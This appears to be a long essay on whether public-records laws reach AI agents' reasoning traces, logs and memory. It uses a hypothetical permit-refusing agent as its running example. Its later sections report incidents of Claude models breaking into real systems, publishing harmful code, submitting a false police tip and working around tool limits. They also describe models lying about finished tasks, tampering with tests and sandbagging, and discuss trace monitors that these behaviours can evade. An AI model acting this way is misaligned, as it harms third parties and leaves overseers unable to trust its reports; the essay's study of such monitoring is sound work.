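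Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for this. If the exemption protects prompts, she argues, agencies could keep any policy an algorithm has touched from public scrutiny. Her objection is more convincing for the AI's output than for the prompts. A prompt in which an official explains why a housing rule seems wasteful is much like a memo to a colleague, which the exemption would normally cover. A list of rules the AI suggested cutting contains nobody's candid opinion, unless it repeats the official's. The phrase "deliberative AI input" could mean either what staff typed or what the AI contributed.

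Colorado Springs gave similar grounds when a local television station asked for its mayor's chatbot conversations. According to Zansberg, the city cited exemptions for deliberative material and for work product assembled for elected officials. Other Colorado bodies have used the deliberative exemption for varied material. The City of Aurora (2024), for example, asked a court to let it withhold a recording of a meeting. But calling a document a draft is not always enough to withhold it. In November 2026 a judge ordered the state's energy commission to release an advisory committee's draft report (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, *Judge orders public disclosure of white paper drafted by Colorado energy commission*, 2026).

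In Pennsylvania, the public media station WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were both working papers for employees' personal use and internal, predecisional deliberations. The state's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals against refusals, largely agreed in February 2026. The argument about deliberations might also work for an agent's trace, but the argument about personal use would hardly work, because no employee wrote the trace.

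WITF did receive one log. According to WPSU, an employee had asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on reforming land-use rules and then asked whether other states had succeeded. ChatGPT praised the policies of California, Oregon and Washington. Some of the same proposals appeared in similar language in Shapiro's Housing Action Plan. The administration replied that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". That could well be true, since housing advocates commonly make these proposals, but an outsider can't judge it from a single conversation.

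The Pennsylvania ruling does not exempt every chat log. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's news media association, describes AI chats as "presumptively public", so an agency has to prove that an exemption applies. Such claims can fail when a judge reviews the documents. Broad + Liberty reported that, in another dispute, a judge who analysed many of the emails ruled that Shapiro's office had improperly invoked the deliberative process privilege.

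### The Kentucky decision

In September 2025 Josh Wood asked Louisville's city government for all ChatGPT histories from the mayor's office since the start of that year. The city refused, and Wood appealed. The Kentucky Attorney General's office upheld the refusal that November in *In re* (2025), decision 25-ORD-365.

Kentucky's statute exempts "preliminary drafts" and "notes" by name, so the office did not apply the two-part federal test. It classified prompts as notes because employees used them to brainstorm and to begin drafting, and it compared them to the yellow pads that officials fill with outlines and doodles. It classified outputs as preliminary drafts because city policy required a human to review everything that AI generated, so an output could never be final.

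Wood had argued that the exemption protects discussion among officials, and that typing into ChatGPT is like talking to an outsider. The office answered that ChatGPT is a software tool and the logs contained no communication with an external individual. Wood had also argued that a chat loses its protection once the city adopts it as part of a final action. Kentucky courts have applied that rule to investigative materials, but the office held that drafts are different because a second draft replaces the first, and whatever the city keeps from either will appear in the final document, which the public can read.

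The decision's reasoning on prompts is fairly persuasive if an employee really was thinking aloud. Its reasoning on outputs is weaker, because it classifies documents by the city's policy instead of by what staff did with them. The decision does not discuss whether the mayor's staff followed that policy.

Spell told Hsieh that every Kingsland ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later, with only the contact details changed. Kingsland had no AI policy, but if it had been in Kentucky and had adopted one like Louisville's, it could have called that output a preliminary draft. The public would still have seen the words in the final policy, but would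 not have learned that ChatGPT had written nearly all of them.

Brummett (2026), in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, defends the decision as doctrinally sound and points to similar protections in federal and Washington State law. He advises agencies that want to limit disclosure to write human review into their AI policies, which gives them a reason to adopt such policies for the wrong purpose. But he concedes that a policy alone probably wouldn't settle a case, and he reminds agencies that Kentucky law forbids them to subvert the intent of the records act. Cities in Washington also released thousands of pages even though they had a similar exemption available, which complicates his comparison. Part of the difference between Louisville and Bellingham may come from each city's choice about what to release.

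Coates' Canons, applying North Carolina law, describes the same exchange differently. The official "makes" the prompt and "receives" the output, and both are subject to the public records law. This doesn't directly contradict the Kentucky decision, because a public record can still be exempt from disclosure, but it does make it harder to dismiss an output as a private note.

### An agent that acts without review

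In a footnote to the Kentucky decision, the attorney general's office did not rule out that a ChatGPT output could be the document that records a final action. Its conclusion depended on Louisville's policy of human review.

Suppose the Mill Lane agent worked for a Kentucky city and emailed the refusal letter without anyone looking at it. The letter would be both an AI output and the city's final action, so the city could not call it a draft. The city would also have trouble calling the log entry preliminary, since it shows that the agent refused the permit and sent the email.

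The trace is a harder case. Without a human reviewer, the city can no longer argue that everything the agent produces is a draft for someone else to finish. But it could still argue that the trace was the agent's preliminary notes for the letter. In Kentucky, notes stay exempt after the final document exists.

The man with the cart would have two good replies. First, the attorney general's office described notes as tools that "a public employee or officer uses in hammering out official action", and no employee used this trace. Second, the office assured requesters that any thoughts the city adopts will appear in the final document, but the letter leaves out the 50-metre rule.

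He could add that the model made the decision within the trace. If the model settles on a refusal halfway down the second page, the rest of the trace comes after the decision and may be the closest thing the city has to a statement of reasons. This argument might persuade a judge who applies the federal test. It is less likely to work in Kentucky, where the exemption is broad. According to Brummett, the exemption has covered the governor's daily schedule and tapes of a county school board's meetings.

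Many agencies will fall somewhere in between, with an official who approves the agent's letters in batches, so that a human has nominally reviewed every one. The event log records the time of each approval, so it could show whether the official had time to read the letters. An official who approved 60 refusals in four minutes can't have read much. Times and approvals are factual, so an agency would struggle to withhold them as deliberation. A requester who expects the city to rely on its review policy should ask for these records along with the trace.

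Pennsylvania would face a similar problem if it introduced such agents. Shapiro's policy allows generative AI only for drafting material that an employee then reviews, and when his office refused WITF's request, it argued that the chats were "research and initial drafting." It could not make that argument about an agent that sends its own letters.

### Can software deliberate?

If the exemption exists to protect candour between people, there seems little reason for it to cover a model's working text, because the prospect of publication would not make the model's output less frank. The Kentucky decision treats ChatGPT as a tool, as did a federal court in Michigan in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a dispute over a litigant's chatbot logs (summarised in National Association of Attorneys General, 2026). On this view, a trace is more like the printout from a calculation than a memo from a junior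 official.

The Michigan court still protected the logs. The plaintiff had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the logs and generated material reflected her own mental impressions. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in Texas and New York also protected litigants' chats in June 2026. In February, a federal judge in New York had ruled against protection in a criminal case where the defendant had consulted Claude without his lawyer asking him to. These cases concern the confidentiality of preparing for litigation, which has its own rules, but they show that a tool's output can expose a person's private thinking even if the tool has no private thinking of its own to protect.

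The same can happen with an agent. Suppose a city asks one to draft options for a new street-trading policy. While searching the department's email, the agent finds a message in which the deputy head calls a councillor's plan unworkable, and it quotes the message in its trace. If the exemption covers the email, the city could reasonably black out the quotation. But that exemption would not justify withholding the next page, where the agent compares the number of permits in four neighbouring towns.

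It would therefore make more sense to ask whose thinking each passage reveals than whether the model deliberates. This would be tedious, since somebody has to go through the trace, and a long one may mix emails, instructions and the model's own text in the same paragraph. Simple cases like Mill Lane would usually be quick. The agent there read a form, two databases and its own notes, so unless the standing instructions contained an official's advice, the trace has no human candour to protect.

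Brummett gives another justification for the exemption, and it fits traces better. Notes may not reflect what the agency finally did, because it may have rejected the ideas in them. A trace can also contain many ideas the model abandoned. If the agent briefly considered refusing the permit because the man's form was untidy, then dropped the idea, a newspaper could present the untidy form as the real reason. This risk is real, but an agency could address it by releasing an explanation with the trace.

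### The UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees freedom-of-information law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, when staff at a public authority use AI for work, their prompts and the information the AI generates are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, they count as recorded information, and the authority must search the tool when a request covers them. The ICO also recommends that the authority move official information from the tool into its own records system and set retention periods for it.

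The ICO adds that inaccuracy does not exempt information from disclosure. An authority that doubts an AI-generated statement should explain its doubts to the requester. Such an explanation would be useful for traces, which may be wrong about the facts or about why the model acted. Under the guidance, neither error would be a reason to withhold them.

The guidance discusses staff who use AI tools but does not mention agents or reasoning traces. A trace stored in an authority's own system would still seem to be recorded information in the ordinary sense. If a trace exists only on a vendor's servers, the authority would first have to determine whether it "holds" the trace, which depends on its legal control over the vendor's files.

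Authorities may still withhold information that falls under the Act. UK law has its own exemptions for government policymaking and the frank exchange of views, though authorities must usually weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. The ICO's position mainly stops an authority from refusing a request earlier, on the grounds that chatbot text isn't information or that nobody needs to look for it.

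### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Other exemptions can apply whether or not anyone was deliberating. A vendor might claim that a raw trace is a trade secret because it reveals how the model works through problems. Vendors that show customers only summaries clearly see some value in keeping the original private. Such claims can be effective. When reporters asked for the Texas governor's emails with Elon Musk and his employees, lawyers for both men fought the release, citing trade secrets among other grounds. According to Talking Points Memo, all but about 200 of the released pages were entirely blacked out. A trade secret claim would be much weaker for the Mill Lane agent's stored notes, which concern food carts and schools and reveal little about the vendor's technology.

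The city would probably have to remove other traders' details from a trace to protect their privacy, but it could still release the rest.

Security exemptions can cover automatically generated logs. In October 2026 a Colorado judge upheld the refusal to release records of when the Secretary of State, Jena Griswold, and her security team swiped their badges at office doors. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Disclosure of Griswold's badge-swipe records at secretary of state's office* (2026) reported that the judge found disclosure could threaten her safety. An agent's event log might similarly reveal an official's working pattern, and a trace from a fraud investigation might show applicants how to avoid detection. In most permit cases these concerns would justify removing some lines but not withholding the whole file.

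### No court has ruled yet

In September 2026 Zansberg wrote that no court had published a decision applying the Freedom of Information Act or a state records law to officials' conversations with chatbots. None seems to have appeared since. The Kentucky and Pennsylvania rulings came from administrative bodies, and the recent court decisions on chatbot logs concern litigants' own files. CSDA (2026), an association of California's special districts, discussed a request in the state for AI prompts and usage logs, but the outcome was not yet known.

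Zansberg thinks existing principles strongly favour disclosure when officials use AI for public business. He expects courts to follow the method they used for email and chat rooms. A judge would first ask whether the material is a public record, and then whether the government has proved that an exemption applies. That burden of proof could matter a great deal for reasoning traces, because a city would need to explain what harm their release would cause, and citing a policy that requires human review wouldn't explain it.

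Zansberg also expects poor retention, high costs and claims of privilege to affect the disputes, according to the summary of his article in Reason. Poor retention may be the most serious of these, because federal agencies can treat many AI exchanges as non-records under the National Archives memo, and the Kentucky decision repeats an older opinion that officials may destroy notes "at will".

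## Who holds the trace, the agency or the vendor?

A public body can only release a document that it has or can get. If a city buys its AI agent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the company runs the model on its own servers, and the raw reasoning trace never leaves those servers in readable form. The city might therefore have no trace to release or withhold, regardless of which exemptions apply.

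### What the customer receives

The three companies use much the same arrangement. The vendor sends back the answer and, if the customer asks, a summary of the reasoning. It can also send an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

According to Anthropic, no setting in Claude returns the raw trace. On current Claude models, even summaries are off by default, so the customer gets an empty reasoning field. If the customer turns summaries on, a different model writes them. The customer also receives an encrypted block containing the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the customer sends it back. OpenAI also supplies summaries only on request, and offers encrypted reasoning to customers who don't store their conversations on its servers.

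Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its encrypted block as a representation of the model's "internal reasoning state", which may not be the trace word for word. Summaries are optional for software that calls the model, but an official who tries a model in Agent Studio, Google's web interface, sees them by default. Google Cloud tells users there that they can view "the full thinking process", but further down describes the same text as abbreviated. An official who read only the first description could in good faith tell a requester that the city had released the whole trace.

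Suppose the Mill Lane agent runs on a current Claude model and its developer left the reasoning settings at their defaults. The city could save the letter, the database queries and a long string of encrypted characters. If the developer turned on summaries, the city would also have a short account of how the agent weighed the fines, the map and its notes, though that account might not mention the 50-metre rule.

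The city could tell the agent to copy its reasoning into the case file, but Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse, and it has a refusal category for this called "reasoning_extraction". Progress updates, the short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching, are a more promising source. A setting still in beta returns them as readable text while hiding the rest. A note such as "Cart is 40 metres from a school, checking stored notes" would be useful in a case file, but the customer gets only a summary of each note, and the model can skip writing them.

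### How long the vendor keeps it

The table compares the three hosted services with gpt-oss, the OpenAI model that customers can run themselves.

| Model | Reasoning the customer can get | Vendor's default retention | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | Summary or encrypted reasoning, on request | At least 30 days for responses in its main interface; hosted agents' data until the customer deletes it | Needs OpenAI's approval; excludes hosted agents |
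| Anthropic, hosted | Encrypted reasoning; summary on request | None for most models; 30 days for the most capable; hosted agents' transcripts until the customer deletes them | By arrangement; generally excludes the most capable models and hosted agents |
| Google, hosted | Encrypted reasoning state; summary on request | Its Interactions API stores conversations unless the customer turns storage off | Customer has to change or avoid several features |
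| gpt-oss on the agency's machines | Raw trace | No vendor copy | Not needed |

These periods apply to prompts and responses, and it is unclear whether vendors keep the raw reasoning for as long. An agency that needs a trace for a year-long appeal can't assume the vendor will still have it after a month, or even the next day.

Zero data retention takes some effort to get. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, through its sales team. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for particular customers, with written notice. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the features that customers must switch off or avoid to get it. One is the Deep Research agent, which stores session data for seven days. Customers can't turn this storage off, though they can delete a session sooner.

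The strongest models come with longer retention, for reasons unrelated to public records. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days because, according to *Covered Models*, some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. It then deletes the data automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. A city using one of these models gets a month's preservation as a side effect, but it would still have to persuade Anthropic to find the Mill Lane run and hand it over.

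Retention policies also change. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, an older help article, gives a 30-day limit for deleting ordinary inputs and outputs, but the current policy is to keep no conversation content by default for most models. A records officer who counted on the 30 days might be relying on a copy that no longer exists.

When an agency buys access to a model through a reseller, a second company can also hold the trace. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers who use certain models, including Claude Fable 5, to choose a setting that instructs AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's developer. An agency that receives a records request would then have two companies to ask.

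### Where agent memory is stored

Agent memory is much easier for an agency to reach. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model only requests changes to its notes, and the customer's own software carries them out. The city could therefore program that software to save a copy before every deletion, or to refuse deletions.

The hosted version stores the notes on Anthropic's servers, but the customer still controls them. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store of up to 2,000 text files, which the customer can open and edit directly. By default the agent can write to the store, and Anthropic warns that hostile text from outside could cause it to save false notes. An applicant might hide such text in a form. The city can prevent this by making a store read-only. If it kept its approved licensing rules in such a store, only an official could add the 50-metre rule.

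A city would have trouble claiming that it doesn't have these notes, because its staff can read, correct, export and redact them whenever they like.

### Running an open-weight model

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. If the city ran one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, on its own machines, it could have the raw trace of every case. OpenAI asks developers who build an interface for gpt-oss to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, though it says its own hosted models won't offer this for now. The convention could also apply to outside companies that host gpt-oss, so a city might not need its own hardware.

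If the city runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the city holds the trace. Its computer generated the trace during city business, and the city can't blame a vendor's policy if somebody deletes it. But the city would have to arrange storage and accept the limits of what an open-weight model can do, which may be enough for street-trading permits.

### The federal test for an agency record

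Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a requester can obtain only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An agency controls a document if the document came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. A publisher had asked the department for court decisions in tax cases. The department objected that the courts had written them, but the Court ruled for the publisher.

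That leaves material in somebody else's hands. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit considered data tapes from a smoking survey, which a contractor held for the department. It looked at four factors:

- whether the document's creator intended to keep or give up control of it
- whether the agency could use and dispose of it as it saw fit
- how far agency staff had read or relied on it
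- how far the agency had integrated it into its own files

The court found that the tapes were agency records, even though the contractor held them, because the contractor had acted for the department and under its close supervision.

Suppose a federal agency had used a hosted model to refuse the man's permit, and no employee had seen the raw trace. The vendor clearly intends to keep control of the trace, since it encrypts the text and trains or configures models to refuse to reveal it. The agency can't use the trace. It may be able to dispose of the trace by deleting a hosted session or choosing zero retention, but that is an odd kind of control for a requester to rely on. The agency's files contain at most an encrypted copy. The man's best argument is that the agency relied on the trace by letting the model decide. A court might well accept this as a reason to preserve the trace and still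 find that the agency doesn't control it.

A summary that staff have read is a much easier case. The vendor supplied it for the agency's use, the agency can copy or delete it, and someone consulted it for official work. If it is also in the case file, all four factors favour disclosure. The public could then obtain one model's description of another model's reasoning, but not the original trace.

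The agency could avoid even this by leaving summaries off. The Act doesn't require agencies to create records, so a requester can't demand a summary that the vendor never supplied. A developer who accepts the default setting may decide whether the agency receives summaries without anyone at the agency having thought about it.

Encrypted blocks don't fit the test neatly. An agency that saves them has obtained them in the course of its duties and has them in its files, but nobody there can read them, and a requester would receive only random-looking characters. Saving them could still be worthwhile because the vendor can decrypt them. But the vendor might lose that ability when it retires a model or changes its keys, so an agency shouldn't treat the blocks as a permanent archive.

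### Records that a contractor keeps for an agency

Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2007 by amending the Freedom of Information Act so that a "record" includes information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". An agency therefore can't defeat a request by storing its records with a contractor.

Whether an AI vendor resembles the warehouse depends on why it has the data. Anthropic keeps a log for 30 days to detect misuse, which serves its own purposes, so the amendment probably doesn't cover that log. Hosted memory and session transcripts are closer to the warehouse's records, because the vendor stores them for the customer until the customer deletes them. But an agency could argue that it hired the vendor to supply working software, not to manage records.

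The wording of the contract could decide whether a vendor holds a trace on the agency's behalf. A 2024 agreement between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI referred to the "Company's record management and data storage processes". That phrase might help a requester show that OpenAI was keeping records for the department. In EPIC's *FedScoop: Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the digital rights group, worried that freedom-of-information staff might be unable or unwilling to search a vendor's systems.

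The duty to preserve raises a similar problem. The National Archives memo states that AI material "passively retained" by a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily "received" by an agency. For the material to count as received, someone has to download it or otherwise capture it in an agency system, and use it for official purposes. On that reading, an agency does not receive a raw trace that it never requests.

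But an agency also "makes" whatever its contractors create on its behalf, and an agent that decides permits on a vendor's servers is arguably creating records on the agency's behalf. The passage on passive retention fits an employee's chatbot history better than a system that makes decisions for the agency. The vendor would presumably answer that it sells a general service and doesn't work on anybody's permits, and the memo doesn't resolve the disagreement.

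### The survey on the contractor's website

A North Carolina court was less receptive to this sort of argument in *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte* (2023), a case described by Coates' Canons. The city had hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to survey its council members online, and their answers existed only on the firm's servers. Charlotte argued that the answers weren't public records, and that it neither possessed them nor had enough control over the firm to demand them.

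The Court of Appeals rejected both points, reasoning that treating a linked survey differently from an attached one would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work". It also held that constructive possession is enough, meaning a present legal right to take possession of something another party holds. Charlotte had that right because its contract required the firm to provide the data promptly, in machine-readable form, whenever the city asked. The firm's duty lasted for the contract's duration and three years afterwards.

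If Mill Lane were in North Carolina, the ruling would strongly support a request for the agent's hosted notes and any stored transcript that the city can open. CSDA published similar advice for California, where a vendor's possession of chatbot logs may not prevent disclosure if the agency can retrieve them. The ruling helps much less with the raw trace, because standard AI terms give the customer no right to see it, whereas Charlotte could have obtained its survey answers by sending an email. A judge who disliked this result could quote the warning about hiding government work, but would still have to find a right to possession.

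Under federal law, an agency's right to obtain records may not be enough to make them agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data from a diabetes study that private researchers conducted with federal grants were not agency records. The government was entitled to obtain the data but had never done so. *Burka* shows that courts can treat a closely supervised contractor differently from a grant recipient. Still, a federal agency that has never used its right to a vendor's traces might be able to refuse a request that Charlotte would have to answer.

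### What the contract would have to say

Most small public bodies presumably accept a vendor's standard terms. Federal agencies often do too, because US procurement rules favour customary commercial licences for commercial software. Larger buyers can negotiate, but most of the options available to them reduce what is kept. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days if the customer accepted its online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract with Google, are exempt by default. A large department with a Master Agreement could therefore leave fewer copies with Google than a small parks office that accepted the online terms.

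A hospital or a police force doesn't want its files on a technology company's servers, and a shorter retention period leaves less for a hacker to steal. Storage that the customer controls might reconcile privacy with record-keeping. Google already keeps the monitoring logs for one restricted Gemini 4 model inside the customer's own cloud environment, and Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which gives customers a similar option. An agency would find it harder to disclaim a log in its own account, though the log would be of limited use without the raw reasoning.

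Charlotte's contract with Ernst & Young is a decent model for a clause on access. A clause for reasoning traces would also have to:

- name the raw trace, because "output" or "contract data" might cover only the answer and the summary
- make the vendor deliver each trace to storage that the agency controls, since a right to ask for it may not be enough under *Forsham*
- set a minimum retention period that takes priority over zero-retention settings
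- require the vendor to decrypt saved blocks, even after the contract ends or the model retires
- allow the agency to disclose the trace, with the vendor having to justify any trade secret claim passage by passage
- bind the model's developer as well as any reseller

Vendors would probably resist most of this. Anthropic says it supplies summaries to prevent misuse, and there is a separate argument that hiding raw traces helps keep them accurate. A federal department with a large budget could at least ask. The city in the Mill Lane case has little bargaining power, but it can turn summaries on, save the encrypted blocks and copy the agent's notes every night. If it wants the trace itself, choosing an open-weight model would probably be easier than changing a vendor's terms.

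## What could investigators and courts do with a preserved trace?

Suppose the city in the Mill Lane case runs an open-weight model and keeps every reasoning trace alongside the event log. An investigator could use a trace to reconstruct a run that went wrong. An auditor could search thousands of traces for a pattern, such as a rule that no official approved, and a judge could compare a trace with the reasons the city gave for a refusal. Each of them could do part of this work with the event log alone. The three uses differ in how much the trace adds and in how much they require trusting what the model wrote.

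### Reconstructing an incident

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened.

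The tip had been on file all along, but apparently the police could not tell from the file that an AI had written it. Anthropic could connect the tip to a model and a task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, working on real websites, submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. An event log can record that a form was submitted, but investigators would often need the task and the reasoning to tell persistence from other explanations, say, that the model mistook the site for a test page.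 Outsiders can't check Anthropic's classification because Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of its methods in September 2026, when it assessed four more serious incidents. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

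Finding these incidents took several attempts. Anthropic identified three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group, found transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and no other case of similar severity turned up.

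An organisation that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost those of both the January and Philadelphia runs before anybody knew to look for them. The EU's six-month minimum retention period would also have expired for the January run by then.

The reasoning in the transcripts helped to distinguish incidents that would look alike in an event log. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloading user data and deleting records. Its trace showed that it had recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target because the company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. An internal Anthropic research model also broke into real accounts, but it had concluded it was in a replica of the internet, and it stopped when it realised its mistake. These errors call for different remedies. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when investigators added clues that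 the attack was unauthorised.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 was harder. The model published harmful code on PyPI, a public library of packages for the Python programming language, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had written repeatedly in its trace that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. Investigators later restarted the run from chosen points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An automated monitor that reads traces would have missed this incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

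Investigators found a possible explanation in the trace and tested it by replaying the run. The city could similarly give its agent the food-cart application again, with the same database results, and run it 50 times with the 50-metre note in memory and 50 times without. If the agent refused 45 times with the note and five times without it, the note clearly matters, regardless of what is in the trace. The city would need the exact inputs, the notes as they stood in March and the same version of the model. The investigator could use the trace to decide which input to change first, and would need the reasoning up to that point to restart a run halfway through.

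A replay still can't establish what happened in one particular run. The research model that stopped its attack on its own kept attacking in most replays, so the original run may have been a lucky exception.

International guidance for developers of AI agents, published in 2026, recommends logging reasoning traces as well as inputs, tool calls and outputs. Under the guidance, the traces should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An agency could cite this as evidence that keeping traces is ordinary good practice, though the guidance isn't binding.

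### Finding patterns across many cases

The city's event logs might show that the agent refused 70% of hot-food carts in one district and 20% elsewhere. They would show less about the cause, which could be the number of schools in that district, unpaid fines, or something about the applicants. If the 50-metre rule was responsible, searching the traces for "50 metres" might reveal it in seconds. Other patterns have no telltale phrase, so the traces have to be interpreted, and with thousands of cases another AI would have to do it.

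OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability, or how well such readers can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating. The full paper on the study, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared three readers. One saw only the trace, another saw only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third saw everything. The reader without the trace was in much the same position as an auditor with only an event log.

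To mark the readers, the researchers needed cases where they already knew the right answer. They got them in several ways:

- They changed one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and measured whether its answers changed. The reader had to work out whether the hint had influenced the model.
- They set mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and asked the reader to find one of those routes in the model's work.
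- They set tasks where the result exposed the conduct. If a coding task was impossible and the tests passed anyway, the model must have tampered with them.

One of these tests is quite close to Mill Lane. The researchers put details such as gender into a model's stored memories about a user, then asked it for advice on topics such as personal finance. If the advice changed, the reader had to detect that the memory had caused the change.

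The study's score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the reader flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears a case that does not. If a reader flags 90 of 100 refusals that relied on the 50-metre rule and clears 80 of 100 that did not, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A reader that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged every case would score 1 × 0 = 0.

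The hint tests need an adjustment because a model might have picked the hinted answer without the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, the model chooses that answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers the model gives when it sees the hint. A reader gets full marks for detecting the hint's influence if it flags at least that share.

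The score doesn't depend on how common the property is, which makes it good for comparing models but can mislead an auditor. Suppose the city has 10,000 refusals and 100 of them relied on an unapproved rule. The reader that scored 0.72 would find 90, but it would also flag 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. With a true negative rate of 0.99, it would raise 99 false alarms, and nearly half its flags would be right. Guan and colleagues' readers often came close to a perfect true negative rate, though they did worse on several tests of misbehaviour. An auditor could use either reader to decide where to look, but a flag wouldn't prove much about one applicant.

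In almost every setting, readers with the trace did substantially better than readers with only actions and answers. Readers with only the trace also did better, although seeing everything generally worked best. Longer traces were easier to read. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. A city choosing an agent for routine permits might well accept that tradeoff.

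However, readers did very badly at detecting when a model had shaped its moral judgement of a story to please the user. They also missed cases in which the model's tools had failed and it lied about having finished the task. Guan and colleagues suspect that a model can tell such a lie without written reasoning. Similarly, an agent deciding an easy permit might apply a bad rule in one line or without mentioning it.

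Asking the model about its conduct afterwards improved the readers' scores, but mainly when they could see the new trace the model wrote while preparing its reply. The reply alone helped less. An investigator who questions an agent should therefore save its reasoning as well as its answers.

The readers were all OpenAI models, which may find OpenAI's traces easier to follow. A bigger problem for public bodies is that the study covered only models whose full traces the researchers could obtain, leaving out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, which supplied only summaries. The study therefore does not show whether a reader could find the same patterns in summaries, which are the most that many agencies will have.

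In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, and OpenAI committed to reporting scores for its future frontier reasoning models. The paper also corrected a flaw in a test of deliberate underperformance. Scores had seemed to fall late in training, but the fall came from cases where the model hadn't really been underperforming, so there was nothing to detect. Even with that correction, newer models do seem to be getting harder to monitor.

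In the same update, OpenAI explains why it measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may omit the step 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves its trace incomplete, but a reader who knows that step can still follow the work. An auditor looking for patterns can tolerate such gaps, and even some false statements, as long as the flags are right often enough to be worth checking. A court reviewing one refusal would want a more complete and accurate trace.

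### Reviewing the reasons for a decision

US courts review a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, saying that principles from earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers defended the refusal on policy grounds, but the Court would not consider them because the Commission had not relied on them at the time. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

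If a federal agency had refused the food cart, *Chenery* would prevent its lawyers from justifying the refusal to a judge by saying that the cart would have blocked a fire hydrant, unless the agency had relied on that when it decided. The event log might show that the agent never looked up any hydrants. The trace could also show how the agent got from 40 metres to a refusal. But winning on this ground might only get the man a new decision, and the agency could refuse him again with a better explanation.

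In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping asks whether chain-of-thought could help AI meet the standards of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts set aside arbitrary federal decisions. Ping argues that an AI tool's decisions would have to fit the evidence, and its explanations would need enough detail for another model or a person to reproduce the result, at least in theory. The explanations would also have to match the process the model followed, because *Chenery* generally rules out justifications that an agency constructs afterwards.

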